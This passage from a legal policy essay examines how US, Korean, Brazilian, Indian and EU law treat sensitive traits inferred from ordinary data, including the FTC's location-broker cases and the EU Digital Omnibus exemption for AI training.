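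| Colorado | Ordinary, unless the retailer uses them for the inference | A sensitive data inference | Get consent first, unless the 24-hour exception applies |
| Washington | Ordinary, in most cases | Consumer health data | Get consent to create it for marketing, and a signed authorisation to sell it |
| Virginia | Ordinary, in most cases | Unclear under the privacy act, but covered by a 2025 law on reproductive health | Get consent before obtaining, disclosing or selling it |

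Washington's answer is the firmest, because the state attorney general's guidance on the My Health My Data Act treats a retailer's "pregnancy prediction score" as health data. Under the same guidance, data about purchases of toilet paper or deodorant would not ordinarily count.

Virginia law covers inferences about reproductive or sexual health more clearly than inferences about other health conditions. Since July 2025, the state's consumer protection statute has required consent for reproductive or sexual health information, including information "derived or extrapolated" from data unrelated to health. If the same retailer used the same receipts to predict diabetes, that provision would not apply, and it would again be unclear whether the prediction counted as a "diagnosis."

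None of the four laws treats a lotion purchase as sensitive merely because someone could infer sensitive information from it. The American laws mostly regulate the act of inferring or the resulting inference. Shops therefore don't have to treat purchases by the 86,000 customers whom a classifier never flags as sensitive data. However, anyone who steals or buys the receipts also gets data that the law does not classify as sensitive.

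### The FTC and sensitive audience segments

The FTC has no list of sensitive traits to apply. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC has to persuade a court that an inference injures people, and its long case against Kochava shows how difficult that can be.

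Kochava, a data broker in Idaho, sold precise location data from hundreds of millions of phones. The FTC sued in August 2022, arguing that buyers could follow a phone to an abortion clinic or a place of worship and then to its owner's home. In May 2023 the court dismissed the complaint but allowed the FTC to amend it. One reason for the dismissal was that Kochava sold data from which others could infer private facts, not the facts themselves. The judge observed that such inferences are often unreliable, since someone who visits a cancer clinic may be there for a relative.

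The Court of Justice faced similar doubt in *Lindenapotheke*, where a customer might have been buying medicine for someone else, but did not consider it an obstacle. The courts' views differ mainly because of the laws they applied. Article 9 prohibits the processing because of the risk, while the FTC has to show likely injury, and an unreliable inference makes injury less likely. But a wrong inference may also cause injury, for example when an employer mistakes a patient's relative for a cancer patient.

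The FTC's amended complaint focused more on what Kochava did with the data. Bloomberg Law's *Kochava Inc. Settles Location Data Trade Practice Suit With FTC* (2026) reports that the company also sold information on ethnicity, income and political affiliation. Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026) adds that it used records of people's movements to sort them into audience segments and sold the lists. The court let this version proceed in February 2024. Selling inferences about people is easier to challenge than selling the data used to make them.

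In December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the Commission announced settlements with two other brokers. Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel had sold location data that Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, described as "revealing consumers' visits to places of worship, medical facilities, and political gatherings". In a separate count, the Commission accused Gravy of selling sensitive inferences, such as medical conditions and religious beliefs, that it had derived from people's movements.

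The FTC's *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) explains that Mobilewalla buys consumer data from others rather than collecting it directly from consumers. Mobilewalla had also kept data from advertising auctions it did not win, much as losing bidders could have done with the data about Grindr's users. The Commission accused it of unfairly targeting people by sensitive characteristics, including pregnant women it had identified by their visits to pregnancy centres.

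Both orders became final in January 2025 and last 20 years. They bar the brokers from selling or using data tied to sensitive places such as clinics, churches and union offices, with some exceptions. Mobilewalla may now collect data from advertising auctions only to take part in them. Gravy had to delete its old location data and any products made from it, unless it had consent or made the data anonymous. Deleting the products matters because a broker that erased the coordinates but kept the label "visits a mosque" would still have the sensitive information.

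### After the change of administration

Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman of the FTC in January 2025, had supported only part of these cases. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he agreed that selling precise location data without consent is unlawful. He also thought it unlawful for a company to categorise people using data collected without their consent and then sell the categories. But he dissented from the counts that treated sorting people by sensitive characteristics as unfair in itself.

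On this view, a company does wrong in how it obtains the data, so a broker with valid consent to collect location can infer religion from it without violating Section 5. The privacy blogger Dissent (2025), in *Data Categories and Surveillance Pricing*, relays a law firm's account of Ferguson's scepticism about the FTC declaring some kinds of data inherently sensitive without a clear basis in statute. The objection is reasonable, because Congress never gave the agency a list of such data and companies had none to consult. Its weakness is that people who agree to share their location with a weather app have not considered what it might show about their faith.

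Ferguson's FTC inherited the Kochava case and settled it in 2026. PPC Land's *FTC closes Kochava location data case with strict consent rules* (2026) reports that the Commission approved the settlement by two votes to none and filed it with the court on 4 May. President Trump had removed the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars Kochava and its subsidiary from selling or disclosing precise location data tied to places on a list, which they must check every three months. The ban does not apply when a consumer deals with them directly, has expressly consented, and has asked for the service that requires the data. The companies must also confirm that people consented to the collection of any location data they buy from suppliers, and must stop using the data if they cannot confirm consent.

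The order's list of sensitive places covers medical facilities, religious organisations, schools and childcare, shelters, and military or federal law enforcement sites. Proskauer notes that it omits union offices and places mainly serving LGBTQ+ people, which earlier orders named, and that the order lasts 10 years instead of 20. The order does not prohibit audience segments based on ethnicity or politics. The ban on sensitive places also does not stop Kochava from selling a prediction that a woman is pregnant if it can make that prediction from her visits to ordinary shops and she consented to the use of her location data.

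A list of places is easy to program and audit, but it fails when the inference comes from a pattern, since a model can detect a change in someone's routine without location data from a clinic. A private class action against Kochava went a little further, and in a settlement approved in November 2025 the company accepted restrictions on using data for machine learning.

The FTC has pulled back in other areas. The California Attorney General complains that the agency closed public comment on its inquiry into surveillance pricing. Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule* reports that the FTC also rescinded a policy requiring health apps to warn users when their medical data had been breached.

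The states have moved in the opposite direction. Proskauer reports that Virginia banned the sale of precise location data in April 2026, with limited exceptions, and that Connecticut followed. A ban on selling the source data applies regardless of what the data reveal. It also blocks sales for harmless uses, such as showing a café chain where its customers come from, unless the seller first anonymizes the data.

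### South Korea's fine on Meta

South Korea's law is closer to the European one. Its Personal Information Protection Act prohibits processing sensitive information, including beliefs, political views, health and sex life, unless the person gives separate consent or another law allows it. On 5 November 2024, the Personal Information Protection Commission announced that it had fined Meta about 21.6 billion won (roughly 14 million euros).

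Between July 2018 and March 2022, Meta collected information that about 980,000 Korean Facebook users had entered in their profiles about their religion, their political views and whether they were in a same-sex union. It also analysed users' behaviour, such as the pages they liked and the advertisements they clicked, to create advertising topics connected with particular religions, homosexuality, transgender identity and defection from North Korea. About 4,000 advertisers used the information. Meta mentioned it only vaguely in its data policy and never asked for separate consent.

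The topic about North Korean defectors is the most troubling of these. Defectors may have relatives in the North, and being identified could endanger them. A list of traits copied from Europe would not obviously include defection, although defection might count as a political opinion.

The fine also covered other failings, including Meta's refusal of users' access requests and a leak of data about ten people. The regulator treated behavioural advertising topics as part of the same violation as disclosed facts. But the 980,000 people counted had filled in their profiles, so the decision does not show how the regulator would treat a company that had only inferred its users' religion. Meta had stopped collecting the profile information and deleted the topics before the decision, which limited what it could change.

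The fine comes to about 22,000 won for each of those users. In a related case in January 2025, the Seoul Administrative Court upheld fines totalling about 100 billion won that the regulator had imposed on Google and Meta in 2022 for using people's activity on other websites for advertising without valid consent. That case concerned ordinary behavioural data, so the court did not decide when such data become sensitive.

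### Brazil's condition of harm

Brazil's General Data Protection Law, in force since 2020, has a list of sensitive data much like the one in Article 9 of the GDPR. A separate provision, Article 11(1), also applies the stricter rules for sensitive data to any processing of personal data that "reveals sensitive personal data and that may cause harm" to the person.

Brazil's data protection law applies its stricter rules when processing reveals sensitive data and may harm the person concerned. The GDPR has no such harm requirement. A courier's list of addresses in a district where most people share a religion might reveal the residents' religion, but using it to deliver parcels harms nobody, so Brazil's ordinary rules apply. If a landlord uses the same addresses to turn tenants away, the stricter rules apply. Brazil can therefore interpret "reveals" broadly without applying the stricter rules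 to every customer file.

The drawback is that someone has to predict harm, starting with the company that wants to use the data. The father who learned of his daughter's pregnancy from Target's advertising would see harm in pram advertisements that a retailer would call harmless. "May cause" is a low threshold, and a strict regulator could find possible harm in almost any inference about health, in which case the condition would exclude few of them. The provision also leaves open whether it covers wrong inferences, a question *Meta* resolved for the EU. A false label can cause harm but does not so easily "reveal" sensitive data.

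### India's single standard

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers "any data about an individual who is identifiable" and has no special categories with stricter rules for health, religion or caste. A company needs consent for a specified purpose, unless its use of the data is on a short list of "legitimate uses". That list does not include the GDPR's general balancing test for legitimate interests.

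A retailer that predicts whether a woman is pregnant needs her consent, just as it would to predict her taste in shoes. The score is data about an identifiable person, whether it is recorded as "0.49" or "pregnant". It therefore doesn't matter whether the score reveals her health, a question that has occupied European courts for years.

In the Indian Act's example of a legitimate use, a customer gives a pharmacy her details and asks for a receipt by text message, and the pharmacy may use the details to send it. Under the German ruling in *Lindenapotheke*, an online pharmacy needed explicit consent just to handle the order. The Indian result is more practical for everyone involved, provided the pharmacy does nothing else with her number.

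India's data protection Act doesn't directly give sensitive data extra protection. A company needs the same consent to guess caste or religion from surnames as to recommend films, and people who click "agree" all day are unlikely to notice the difference. Sensitivity is only one factor the government considers when deciding which large companies must carry out impact assessments and audits. The Act also doesn't apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, so a company could argue that it may infer a user's religion from her public posts without asking. In *Schrems*, by contrast, the Court of Justice held that a person's public statement didn't allow a company to use other data about them on the same subject.

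Most of this has not yet taken effect. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025, and under the timetable it set then, companies' main duties begin in May 2027. Until then, companies remain subject to older rules from 2011. Those rules do have a list of sensitive data, which includes health, sexual orientation and passwords but not religion, caste or politics.

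## Whether to keep, narrow or replace the rule

Unlike India, countries that list sensitive data have to decide whether the list includes data from which somebody could infer a listed trait. If it does, the rule covers nearly every long record of a person's life. If it includes only data that state the trait, the rule misses most predictions.

It is hard to find a line in between because many pieces of weak evidence can add up to a strong inference. Suppose 5 per cent of a shop's customers have an illness, and a certain product is 1.2 times as common in their baskets as in other people's. Buying it raises a customer's probability of having the illness from 5 to 5.9 per cent, and few people would say that this reveals her health. But if she buys 20 such products, and each is independent evidence, her odds rise by a factor of 1.2 to the power of 20, or about 38, and the probability becomes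 67 per cent. The evidence from real purchases overlaps, so the true probability would be lower, but no single product would account for it.

Solove concludes that privacy laws are "in a bind" whether or not they recognise inferences. He cites an overview of 327 studies in which researchers inferred traits such as health, religion and sexual orientation. The overview shows how many traits people have tried to infer, but it is weaker evidence of how often inference works, because researchers seldom publish their failures.

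### Whether everything reveals everything

In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) dispute the premise that AI can infer "everything from everything". They use "privacy nihilism" to mean accepting that premise and therefore giving up on legal distinctions between types of data.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum's objection is about validity, or whether a model measures what its developers say it measures. A typical study of political orientation collects whatever data are available about social media users who have stated their party, such as their likes and number of friends. A model learns which patterns go with which party, then labels users who have said nothing about politics. The developers never have to define political orientation or explain why the number of someone's friends should be related to it. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this conceptual overfitting, in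 which developers force a complex concept to fit data that represent it poorly or are irrelevant to it. They compare it to a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, although he lost them in the park.

They contrast such models with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and won its developers a Nobel Prize. AlphaFold learned from a database that more than 50,000 biologists had contributed to since 1971. No comparable database of sexual orientations exists, and people would disagree about what it should record.

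This is a good argument against treating every correlation as a discovery. The argument would be weaker if a model trained on people who state their politics publicly also worked for people who don't, in another country and some years later, when checked against a confidential survey. It would be weaker still if the data had no plausible connection with the trait.

The evidence so far is mixed. In the Amazon study by Berke and colleagues, one of the purchases that best predicted diabetes was a sharps container, a connection people can make without a machine. Race is a harder case for Engelmann and Nissenbaum because the model combined many weak signals, such as pickle purchases, though one could suggest a link between food and culture there too. In the chat histories that Zaman and Garimella studied, the language model may have predicted voting preferences no better than always guessing the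 most common answer.

The dilemma still arises as long as most long records reveal something on the list, even if not every record reveals everything on it. The argument from validity is much less effective against this weaker claim.

A poor measurement can also do harm. Engelmann and Nissenbaum mention American insurers that use credit scores to set premiums. These insurers care whether the score predicts claims and don't need a theory of why it does. A person can still lose a job because a bad model labels them as depressed, and in the EU, Article 9 covers false labels as well as true ones. The argument is more useful to a judge deciding whether unanalysed source data are sensitive. A published model that found a trait in similar data is not enough to show that these data reveal it.

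Engelmann and Nissenbaum do not think the law should rely on data types alone. They prefer frameworks such as Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, which also considers who shares the information with whom and for what purpose. Under this approach, a shop that uses receipts to handle returns and one that uses them to look for pregnant customers are doing different things with the same data. But somebody must still decide which uses are appropriate, and shops and their customers may disagree.

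### Regulating by harm and risk

In his 2023 article *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove proposes replacing the list of sensitive categories with protection matched to the harm and risk of each use of data. He argues that nobody can tell how much protection data need by looking at the data alone.

A law of this kind might require a shop to list its uses of customer data, estimate how likely and how serious the harm from each would be, and adopt safeguards to match. Lawmakers could ban the most dangerous uses outright. Such a law would not restrict a courier's address list. It could also stop a betting company from targeting people whom a model classifies as impulsive, which Article 9 probably does not do.

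In his 2026 essay, Solove adds that inference makes individual control over data "a complete farce", because people cannot know what they are giving away. If he is right, this counts against Article 9 too, since private firms mostly need explicit consent to lift its ban. The criticism is convincing when customers accept a general privacy notice without reading it, but less so when a firm explicitly asks a customer to consent to a pregnancy estimate, because that would give her real control.

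The harder problem is who would judge the risk. Suppose the shop in the earlier example sends vouchers for a food supplement to the 14,000 customers it flags as ill, and one in a thousand of them suffers serious harm because a relative or an employer sees the envelope. The shop could honestly describe the average risk across its 100,000 customers as tiny, even though 14 of them were seriously harmed.

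Only the shop knows what it plans to do, so it would have to make the first assessment, but it would have a commercial reason to find the risk low. A regulator could check the assessment, but an authority as small as Norway's would struggle to do so for every company. Courts tend to get involved late and may want more proof of harm than anyone can supply. The FTC's first complaint against Kochava failed partly because the company had sold only data from which others could draw inferences.

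A legislature could avoid much of this by deciding in advance which uses are too dangerous. The EU has done so for couriers and for biometric systems, but both times it wrote another list of traits. Such lists are hard to avoid, since one can barely describe the harm of outing somebody without mentioning sexual orientation. Solove's approach would therefore probably produce lists of forbidden uses and inferences, though these would still be easier to apply than a rule that makes a shop guess what someone might infer from its receipts.

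Solove's proposal also carries a political risk, because a government looking to deregulate might end the sensitive category without adopting the stricter rules he wants for harmful uses of ordinary data. If the EU repealed Article 9 and added nothing, a shop could often justify a pregnancy score by its legitimate interests under Article 6.

### Keeping the prohibition but limiting it

The main argument for keeping Article 9 is that it puts the burden on the company from the start. The Norwegian authority did not have to find a Grindr user who had lost a job or been attacked, and Grindr could not defend itself by showing that its advertising had done little damage, because the legislature had already decided that such data are too dangerous to process without an exemption. People who distrust companies' risk assessments have good reason to prefer this rule.

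EDRi's *Why Digital Omnibus puts GDPR ePrivacy at risk* (2025) supports including predictions because "modern discrimination happens through inference". A ban that covered only what people disclose would not protect them from this, and companies need such disclosures less and less.

A prohibition loses much of its advantage, however, if people cannot tell what it prohibits. A database entry reading "diabetes likely" is clearly about health, but whether a year of grocery receipts is depends on the products, the models available to analyze them and the judge who decides the case. Each time a court extends Article 9 to weaker evidence, it protects more people but makes it harder to tell what the rule covers.

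Quinn and Malgieri favour combining purpose-based and context-based definitions of sensitive data, but the effect depends heavily on how the two are combined. If data were sensitive only when the controller both intended to draw the inference and held the data in a context that made it possible, the rule would exclude the partner's name in *OT* and the pharmacy orders in *Lindenapotheke*, because neither controller wanted to learn anything sensitive. If either condition were enough, the rule would cover both cases. It would also cover the shop's receipts once the shop set out to look for illnesses in them, however inaccurate its model was.

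The second version is better, but it does not remove the uncertainty about context. A shop that never analyses its receipts would still need to know how easily an outsider could learn something from them. Lawmakers could make that uncertainty matter less by attaching different duties to the two conditions. A company that deliberately predicts a listed trait would need explicit consent or another exemption. If a company merely holds data that others could use to predict such a trait, it would have to secure the data and control who gets them, but it would not need consent to keep them. Records that reveal a trait to any reader, such as a list of a gay dating app's users, would stay under the full ban.

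This resembles what Colorado does for location records, and it would suit supermarkets and couriers much better than a single rule. It would also make it easier to stop a thief or buyer from using the data than a rule that ignored receipts would. But it would probably require legislation, because Article 9(1) either applies to data or does not, and the Court of Justice cannot easily create an intermediate category.

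### The leaked draft of November 2025

The European Commission considered a much blunter amendment in its Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify several digital laws, including the GDPR. A draft leaked shortly before publication in November 2025, quoted by PYMNTS, limited Article 9's extra protection to data that "directly reveals in relation to a specific data subject" a trait such as health status or political views. It excluded information derived by an "intellectual operation involving comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction".

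That phrase closely follows the Court's formula in *OT*, so the drafters evidently meant to reverse that case law. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, the change would probably have kept protection for statements such as "I am Muslim" but removed it for visits to a health clinic or a political website.

The treatment of finished predictions is less certain. *EU Digital Omnibus Package*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, says that inferred traits would no longer "automatically" qualify as sensitive. Austrian Post's label "very high" beside a party's name seems to reveal a person's politics directly, but the company had inferred it. If the label's origin were decisive, as the exclusion suggests, the company could have tried to justify its labels by legitimate interests, while a voter who typed the same preference into a form would have kept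 the stricter protection. Companies would then have had a legal reason to predict people's politics instead of asking about them.

Supporters of the amendment could point to *Lindenapotheke*, because a pharmacist who only wants to deliver hay-fever tablets would no longer have needed explicit consent. Inferred data would still have been personal data, so companies would have needed a legal basis to use them, and customers could have objected to marketing based on them. But the draft would also have removed protection from people whom other companies profile on purpose. A narrower amendment could have exempted ordinary source data and kept the ban on deliberate inference.

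The change would also have weakened the bans on sensitive profiling in the Digital Services Act and the political advertising regulation, without amending either law.

Critics responded quickly. Verfassungsblog's *The Omnibus Package of the EU Commission* (2025) was subtitled "Or How to Kill Data Protection Fast". noyb said that many parts of the leaked reform would overturn the Court's case law and violate the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A legislature may change a statute after judges have interpreted it, but it must still comply with the Charter. The Court had justified its broad reading partly by the seriousness of the interference with fundamental rights, so it might have interpreted even the new wording broadly.

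The Commission dropped the amendment before publishing the proposal on 19 November. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*, the amendment had been the most controversial part of the leaked version. Newman (2025) reported the next day, in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, that Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, was "quite relieved".

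The approaches differ most clearly when one applies them to the same three kinds of data:

| Approach | Receipts kept only for returns | Pregnancy score | Partner's name on a public website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current EU law | Unclear for long histories | Sensitive, on the better view | Sensitive if it indirectly discloses sexual orientation |
| Harm and risk | Ordinary rules, if the risk is low | Depends on the use | Depends on the likely harm |
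| Purpose or context | Usually ordinary | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| Leaked draft | Ordinary | Probably ordinary | Ordinary |

### Leftover sensitive data in AI systems

The published proposal kept the definition in Article 9(1) unchanged and added exemptions. The exemption most relevant to inference, Article 9(2)(k), would allow processing of special category data "in the context of the development and operation" of an AI system or model. It addresses the problem that the Cologne court faced with Meta's training data.

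The conditions are in a new Article 9(5). The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, shows how national governments began to revise them. The Council is the institution in which those governments negotiate EU laws, and the country holding its rotating presidency drafts the compromises. Under the February text, a developer would have to take three steps:

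1. It takes technical and organisational measures to avoid collecting or otherwise processing special category data.
2. If it nevertheless identifies such data in its datasets or in the model, it removes them.
3. If removal would take disproportionate effort, it prevents the data from being used to produce outputs, disclosed or made available to others.

The explanatory recital mentions a developer who would have to re-engineer a model to remove sensitive data it has memorised. It also says that the exemption does not apply where the sensitive data are necessary for the purpose of the processing. A shop that builds a model to detect pregnancies therefore could not rely on the exemption, because the model's purpose is to predict a sensitive trait.

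Some sensitive posts will inevitably get past a filter. For example, if a developer collects a billion posts and 1 per cent of them contain sensitive facts about identifiable people, a filter that catches 95 per cent of those will miss 500,000. Without an exemption, the developer's only legally safe course might be not to train on such text at all.

The filter must itself infer who is ill or gay to find posts that indirectly reveal an illness or a sexual orientation. If courts read Article 9 more broadly, the developer must make more of these inferences and delete more harmless text. A filter that looks only for explicit statements would be less intrusive but would leave many indirect revelations in the data. The text does not define when a developer's effort becomes disproportionate.

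It is also unclear how the exemption would apply to new inferences. A model might guess that a user is pregnant from her request for a dinner menu. Unlike another woman's diagnosis that the model memorised from a friend's post, this guess is not left over from the training data. The provider might still rely on the exemption, because the exemption covers the operation of AI systems and the guess was a by-product. But the duties to find and remove data fit stored text much better than a guess that disappears when the reply is finished.

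The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor delivered a joint opinion on the Digital Omnibus on 10 February. In April the Cypriot presidency of the Council of the EU proposed limiting the exemption to "incidental and residual" processing. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note for national delegations, says that this aligns with the joint opinion and that the exemption is meant for a controller that does not initially intend to process sensitive data but ends up processing some through its main activity. That wording would help a chatbot provider whose model occasionally guesses sensitive information, but would exclude one that builds a feature to estimate users' mental health. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Board and the Supervisor also asked for wording that favours less intrusive methods, where reasonable, in another new exemption, which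 covers confirming people's identity with biometric data under their own control.

Some governments disliked the exemption in principle. In comments to the Council of the EU, Latvia objected that a rule for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality. The objection is fair, because a company that finds stray diagnoses in an archive of customer letters gets no such exemption, even though it may not have meant to collect them either. A rule covering all incidental sensitive data would be more consistent, but it would also create a much larger exception to Article 9.

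### Legitimate interests and pseudonyms

A developer also needs a legal basis under Article 6. The Commission proposed a new Article 88c stating that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. The April note recommended dropping it, because data protection authorities had already accepted legitimate interests as a possible basis and the article would add no legal certainty. The Irish presidency, which took over in July, brought the idea back as Article 88bis.

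Max Schrems, quoted in noyb's *AI* (2026), calls the result "a digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb argues that companies could do almost anything with personal data "in the context of AI", and that the safeguards mentioned in the article already apply. It seems right about the right to object, which exists for all processing based on legitimate interests. But its claim that companies could do almost anything goes too far for sensitive data. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German account of the Council's position, reports that training data may contain sensitive data only incidentally and that companies must delete any they find. If deletion is technically impossible, they must keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The balancing test for legitimate interests also remains.

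noyb's concern is more convincing for predictions outside Article 9. A company that uses AI to estimate customers' income or impulsiveness already tends to rely on legitimate interests, and an article endorsing that basis would make it harder to challenge. The dispute over whether a label reveals a listed trait would then matter even more.

The Commission had also proposed to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for a company unable to identify the person. The Council kept the existing definition but, KIberblick reports, added a similar rule for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Under that rule, a company that bought coded purchase histories and could not identify the customers would not be handling personal data, so it could predict which codes belong to pregnant women without Article 9 applying. Passing the results to a shop that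 can match the codes to names would again count as processing personal data, and a firm working on the shop's behalf would stay under the GDPR throughout. The rule could still let companies build and test models that predict sensitive traits with much less supervision.

Business groups and their allies have criticised the Council for changing too little. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation, headlined its response *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, "The Council backs away from simplifying GDPR rules". Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised a compromise of 21 May for removing three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms. The blog also predicted that authorities which had turned the GDPR into a "law of everything" would read any new exemptions narrowly. This is plausible because the Court of Justice normally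 interprets exemptions from Article 9 strictly. A developer would be unwise to assume that removing data takes "disproportionate effort" merely because it is expensive.

EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed some deletions that business groups regretted, including the removal of the new definition of personal data.

### The state of the negotiations

The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). noyb describes Germany as a supporter, but it may be referring to the AI article and not the final vote. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Germany had wanted to exempt certain companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR altogether, so its opposition was not a defence of Article 9. Observers considered the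 exemption idea unrealistic. Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify using real personal data for training. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark pressed for further changes to the law.

The European Parliament is further from agreement. Its two lead negotiators, the social democrat Marina Kaljurand and the conservative Aura Salla, had more than 1,500 amendments to consider in early October. Kaljurand says she will not compromise on data protection. Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda" and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data.

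Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027. It must do so before it can begin negotiating the final text with the Council and the Commission, and any part of the AI exemption could still change.
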